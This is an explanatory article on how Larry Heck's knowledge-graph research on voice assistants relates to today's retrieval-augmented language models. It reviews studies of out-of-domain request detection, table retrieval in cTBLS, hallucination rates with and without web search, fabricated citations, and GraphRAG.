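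They tested the detector on 899 requests about businesses, covering 10 supported intents, such as finding stock information, and 27 unsupported ones. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false acceptances are equally likely. The last column gives the miss rate at a stricter threshold, where the system accepts only 10% of unsupported requests.

| Training for the background model | Equal error rate | Misses at 10% false acceptances |
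|---|---|---|
| No background model | 36.5% | 73.4% |
| Phrases mined with the graph | 27.0% | 53.5% |
| Hand-written requests | 26.4% | 54.3% |
| Both | 25.2% | 47.8% |

The mined phrases worked about as well as the hand-written requests at these two thresholds, and the combination worked best. At more lenient thresholds, the hand-written requests were significantly better.

The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose half of all requests are supported, a miss carries a penalty of 1 and a false acceptance carries a penalty of 5. With both kinds of training data, the equal-error threshold has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.252 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.252, or about 0.76. The stricter threshold has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.478 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.10, or about 0.49. The stricter threshold is better in this case, but with it the assistant declines almost half of the requests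 it could have handled.

Rejecting requests from other domains was much easier. A detector with a background model trained on hotel and restaurant requests had an equal error rate of 9.5% when the unsupported requests were about films.

The detector predicts whether the application supports a kind of request, not whether the graph contains the particular fact. If an assistant supports questions about awards, it will probably accept "Did Avatar get any of the Oscars?" even when the graph has no record of the film's awards. The query then returns nothing, which could mean that the film won no Oscars or that nobody entered them. An assistant that answers "no" whenever a query returns nothing will sometimes be wrong.

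### Asking the user for help

Heck later argued, in *Invited Talk 2 Q/A* at a workshop on dialogue systems, that an assistant should try to learn from the user when it cannot complete a task. He proposed that it ask "can you teach me?" instead of saying that it does not know how. He compared the human to a master and the assistant to an apprentice.

In an interview with the Georgia Research Alliance, Heck gave the example of a user who wants "back-row seats" for a show. If the assistant doesn't understand the phrase, the user can show it a diagram of the theatre. He wanted assistants to share what they learn this way so they could help others with the same request, although he acknowledged that sharing raises privacy questions.

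Users are good at teaching an assistant what they mean by "back-row seats", but they can be wrong about facts. If one user taught an assistant the wrong release date for a film, sharing that date would spread the error. An assistant that learned facts from users would need a way to check them, as Wikidata's volunteers checked statements from Freebase.

### Were the answers true?

None of the Microsoft experiments measured whether the assistant's final answers were true. The system in the 2013 paper uses the relations it detects to query a knowledge base, but its score of 59.9% is only for detecting the relations. The more detailed results in the patent also cover only this step. The 2012 study scored decisions to accept or reject a request.

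The 2014 study came closest to allowing a test of answers, because annotators had written SPARQL queries for the film requests. The researchers used these queries only to identify the correct relations, but they could also have run them and compared the results with those from the system's own queries. Matching results would have shown only that the system retrieved what Freebase contained, so checking whether the answers were true would have required another source.

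## How does the idea carry over to language models that retrieve facts?

Heck has connected his Microsoft work to today's language models. In *cTBLS*, Sundar and Heck (2023) listed several papers from that period as early work on grounding responses in real-world knowledge. They wrote that this early work aimed to improve the "prior information" available for open-domain dialogue, and that researchers had more recently begun to use grounding to counter hallucination, in which a language model makes a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by its sources.

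This account fits the Microsoft experiments, which measured how well a system understood requests. But the list is loose, because it includes the 2014 paper on weighting people's roles in films but also one on using eye gaze to understand requests, and it leaves out the 2013 parser.

The link to accuracy is more direct in *Larry Heck*, an undated profile of him from AI-CARING, a research institute led by Georgia Tech. According to the profile, fluent language models "can make mistakes when high precision is required", for example in medical or tax advice. Heck's remedy is situated knowledge, meaning knowledge of the user and their circumstances, such as a document or map they are discussing with the assistant. The profile describes the resulting systems as "much more accurate" but gives no measurements.

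### The model now writes the answer

A large language model can interpret most requests without a parser like Microsoft's. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model also writes the answer, using retrieved material that a program has added to its prompt.

Suppose the user asks when *Avatar* came out. If the older assistant sent the right query, it returned whatever date was in Freebase. A language model given the same triple in its prompt will probably repeat the date, but it can also misread the triple, add a false detail or use a different date from its training. Unlike the older assistant, it can attempt requests that match nothing in a schema, such as "movies that will keep me up all night".

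Heck also worked on retrieval. In 2013, he and five co-authors, led by Po-Sen Huang, published a search model that trained neural networks on records of what people searched for and clicked. The networks turned queries and web pages into vectors (lists of numbers) and placed each query close to the pages people had clicked, so a query could match a page that used different words. Sundar and Heck named this model and Dense Passage Retrieval, a 2020 method for finding passages of text, as inspirations for their own retriever.

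### How cTBLS answered questions from tables

cTBLS, short for Conversational Tables, answers a series of questions about a table. Sundar and Heck tested it on HybriDialogue, a collection of about 4,800 conversations based on Wikipedia. The system used GPT-3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced, but its three steps show clearly where such a system can fail.

The first step is to find the right table. One neural network turns the question into a vector q, and another turns each table's title and surrounding text into a vector τ. The system picks the table whose vector is closest to the question's. Training minimises the loss

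L = −log( e^(q·τ) / ( e^(q·τ) + Σᵢ e^(q·τᵢ) ) )

where τ is the correct table and each τᵢ is a wrong one. The product q·τ is larger when the two vectors are more alike. With one wrong table and equal products, the loss is 0.69. If the correct table's product rises to 0.8 and the wrong one's falls to 0.2, the loss drops to 0.44.

The trained retriever ranked the correct table first for 77.7% of opening questions, compared with 34.5% for a standard keyword search.

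Next, the system ranks the table's cells by their relevance to the conversation so far. Training pushes each wrong cell away until it is at least a fixed distance further from the conversation than the correct one. The system ranked the correct cell first for 55.9% of follow-up questions and in the top three for 77.8%.

Finally, GPT-3.5 receives the conversation, the new question and up to three cells, and writes a reply. Sundar and Heck could not include more cells because prompt length was limited.

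In a conversation about a football stadium in the Faroe Islands, the user asked, "Which team plays there?" GPT-3.5 named the wrong club when it had no cells, and another wrong club when it had one cell containing only the stadium's name. It answered correctly when it had all three cells, the third of which contained the right club, EB/Streymur.

Another user asked how many on a list of the ten most valuable companies in 2002 were in the oil and gas industry. The system retrieved all three correct rows, for ExxonMobil, Royal Dutch Shell and BP, but GPT-3.5 replied that there were 10 publicly traded companies. A database query can count matching rows exactly, so the older way of producing answers had an advantage on this task.

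### How much did retrieval help?

Sundar and Heck asked crowd workers whether each answer gave the same information as a reference answer, and treated the workers' judgments as a measure of hallucination.

| System | Language model | Cells in the prompt | Answers matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier HybriDialogue system | DialoGPT | 1 | 12.4% |
| cTBLS without retrieved cells | GPT-3.5 | 0 | 30.6% |
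| cTBLS | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 45.6% |
| cTBLS | GPT-3.5 | 3 | 50.0% |

The paper's main result is a fourfold improvement over the earlier system, but that system used a weaker language model. GPT-3.5 did about 2.5 times as well as the earlier system even without any retrieved cells. Its rise from 30.6% without retrieved cells to 50.0% with them is a better estimate of what retrieval added.

Even that estimate is rough. All the versions compared started from the correct table, so mistakes in the first step did not affect their scores. The workers also accepted answers with extra information as long as they included everything in the reference, so a correct answer with an invented detail could pass.

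If the answers that the workers judged were typical, the 50.0% also means that GPT-3.5 missed the reference answer on at least a quarter of the questions even though the correct cell was in its prompt. Some of these misses may reflect strict scoring, since two workers had to agree that an answer matched.

An automatic measure allowed Sundar and Heck to include errors in finding the table. ROUGE-1 precision is the share of words in an answer that also occur in the reference. The scores with GPT-3.5 were:

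| Source of the table | One cell | Three cells |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.428 | 0.475 |
| Trained retriever | 0.494 | 0.560 |
| Correct table supplied | 0.603 | 0.642 |

Without any cells, GPT-3.5 scored 0.487, higher than with keyword search. The version without cells received two worked examples in its prompt, while the others received none and wrote longer answers. Longer answers tend to lower this score even when they are correct, so the comparison may not show that poor retrieval is worse than none.

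### Can a retriever find what it does not know?

Heck's lab later studied the retriever itself. In *Dense Passage Retrieval*, Reichman and Heck (2024) found that training a retriever changes how BERT, the language model inside many retrievers of this type, stores knowledge, but probably not how much it stores. The retrievers also seemed able to find only facts that the model already contained. If this is generally true, retrieval is weakest for new and obscure facts, where it would be most useful.

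*Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), a later attempt to reproduce the work, supports part of it. Performance again depended mainly on knowledge acquired before retrieval training, including in a second type of retriever. But the part of the system that encodes passages did not behave as Reichman and Heck had claimed, and the paper concluded that their findings depend on the retriever's design and the task.

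The lab also continued its work on tables. *iTBLS* (2024) introduced a dataset of conversations about tables from scientific papers. Users in these conversations ask for facts from a table and also request changes and additions to it.

### Language models with web search

Many assistants now use web search the way cTBLS used its table retriever. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without web search on difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge then opened the sources and checked whether they supported the claims.

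The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both ways. Newer models have since replaced both. The programming column shows the percentage of replies that contained an invented package, function or similar error, while the columns for other subjects show the percentage of claims that were hallucinated.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
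|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| With search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| With search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. But it made little difference to GPT-5.2-thinking on law, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming with search.

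Most of the remaining errors were in what the models claimed about their sources. On research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of wrong or non-existent references from 28.1% to 6.4%. But the cited source still did not support the claim in 51.6% of cases, down from 73.8%. One model cited a real paper for a test and described the test as including time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper says the answers should not change over time. Fan and colleagues suggest that models struggled partly because they could not open PDF files from the search results.

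These rates are high because the researchers chose difficult questions and counted any unsupported claim as a hallucination, even if it was true. Search works much better for simple facts. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A question about the release date of *Avatar* is more like those in SimpleQA than those in HalluHard.

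Finding a fact and staying faithful to a document are also somewhat separate skills. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored models on both in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. On questions that required search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.9%. But on long answers based only on a supplied document, the newer model scored 69.0% and the older one 74.2%. The leaderboard also tests models' memory, but with different questions, so the difference between the memory and search scores does not show how much search helps.

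A system that searches more can also invent more sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) examined the web links in models' answers. Among eight models with search, 4.8% of links were made up. The rate was 10.7% for two "deep research" agents, which carry out many searches before writing a report, but it was much higher for Google's agent (13.3%) than for OpenAI's (3.5%). OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, which could explain its lower rate, but the researchers could not confirm this. Such a rule would resemble the Microsoft design, in which every film in an answer had to come from the graph.

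### Conversations and missing answers

Follow-up questions make retrieval harder because they often depend on earlier turns. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition on this problem. The system rewrites each question in five ways, searches with all five versions and combines the results. It ranked first of 38 entries at finding passages.

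When the organisers supplied the right passages, the system's answers scored 0.7698 on a combined measure of quality. When it had to find the passages itself, the score fell to 0.5409, and the system placed 11th of 29. The paper attributes the drop partly to retrieval errors but mainly to difficulty judging whether the passages contained an answer.

In development tests, the system accepted 95.8% of answerable questions but recognised only 21.8% of unanswerable ones. It used several language models as judges. Those that examined the retrieved text often detected that evidence was missing, while the one that examined the draft answer tended to accept anything plausible. A stricter version recognised 27.3% of unanswerable questions but accepted only 92.3% of answerable ones. Heck and Hakkani-Tür faced the same trade-off in 2012 when they set a threshold for declining requests.

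Mistakes can also persist in a conversation. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, and that hallucinations became more common in later turns. Programming was an exception, perhaps because the questions became narrower as the conversation went on.

### Errors with the right facts in the prompt

In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could avoid these problems if it received clean triples instead of web pages. They asked it 5,000 questions about films and gave it about 20 triples with each one, such as (*Conspiracy*, release year, 2001), including the facts needed for the answer. The model still made mistakes.

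To find out why, the researchers measured how much of the model's attention went to the triples that led directly to the answer, and how closely its internal representation of the answer matched the supplied facts. They divided the answers into four groups according to these measurements. Among answers with broad attention, the error rate was 5.0% for those with a close match and 22.2% for those with a poor match. On questions that required two linked facts, one group had an error rate of 54.4%. On questions about tables, all four groups had error rates above 80%.

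Li and his co-authors concluded that the model sometimes relies on its memory instead of the supplied facts. This explanation is tentative, because both measurements correlated only weakly with errors and they did not intervene to test cause and effect. The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and no model in the study had more than 7 billion parameters, so the error rates are weak evidence about current leading models. They do show that a model can answer incorrectly even when its source is correct.

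### Are graphs better than plain text?

Some developers now combine language models with graphs in an approach called GraphRAG. These systems follow links between people, events or topics to find material that a search for similar text might miss. Programs build many of these graphs by extracting entities and links from documents, whereas people edited Freebase.

The extra links can bring in irrelevant material. For example, a question about the effects of climate change might lead through a weak link to passages about economic policy. *LinearRAG* (2025), which proposes a new way to build the graphs, compared existing graph methods with plain text retrieval. The graph methods found somewhat more of the necessary evidence, but their relevance scores were between 36.86% and 54.61%, compared with 62.87% for plain retrieval.

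Retrieving more material also brings diminishing returns. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) compared nine set-ups, including plain retrieval, graphs and agents that plan several searches. Answers did not improve in proportion to the amount retrieved, so measuring only retrieval exaggerates the benefits of the more advanced systems.

The better choice probably depends on the question. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) recommends plain retrieval for separate facts and graphs for questions about how things are connected. By this reasoning, plain retrieval is enough to find out who directed *Avatar*. A graph is more useful for finding actors who have worked with both James Cameron and Steven Spielberg, because the answer depends on links between many films.

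### Heck's current priorities

Heck did not discuss retrieval in the published version of his 2026 interview with the Georgia Research Alliance, which focused on making conversation with a digital avatar more natural. His lab is studying conversational moves and how language models represent emotion, which it has found is spread across many parts of a model. The lab is also trying to reduce delays by running smaller models on the user's device. It speeds these up with speculative decoding, in which a program guesses several words ahead and then checks the guesses.

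Heck's work on machine unlearning is closer to grounding because it concerns the information a model retains. An editor can remove a fact from a knowledge graph by deleting a triple, but a language model has no single entry to delete. Heck said that retraining a large model whenever someone wants information removed is impractical because building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. His lab is looking for ways to remove particular knowledge without disturbing the rest, and has received a patent for its work.

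Heck gave privacy law and harmful or biased responses as reasons for making a model unlearn facts. This might also make retrieval more reliable, since a model that has lost an outdated fact cannot use it instead of a newer one in the prompt.
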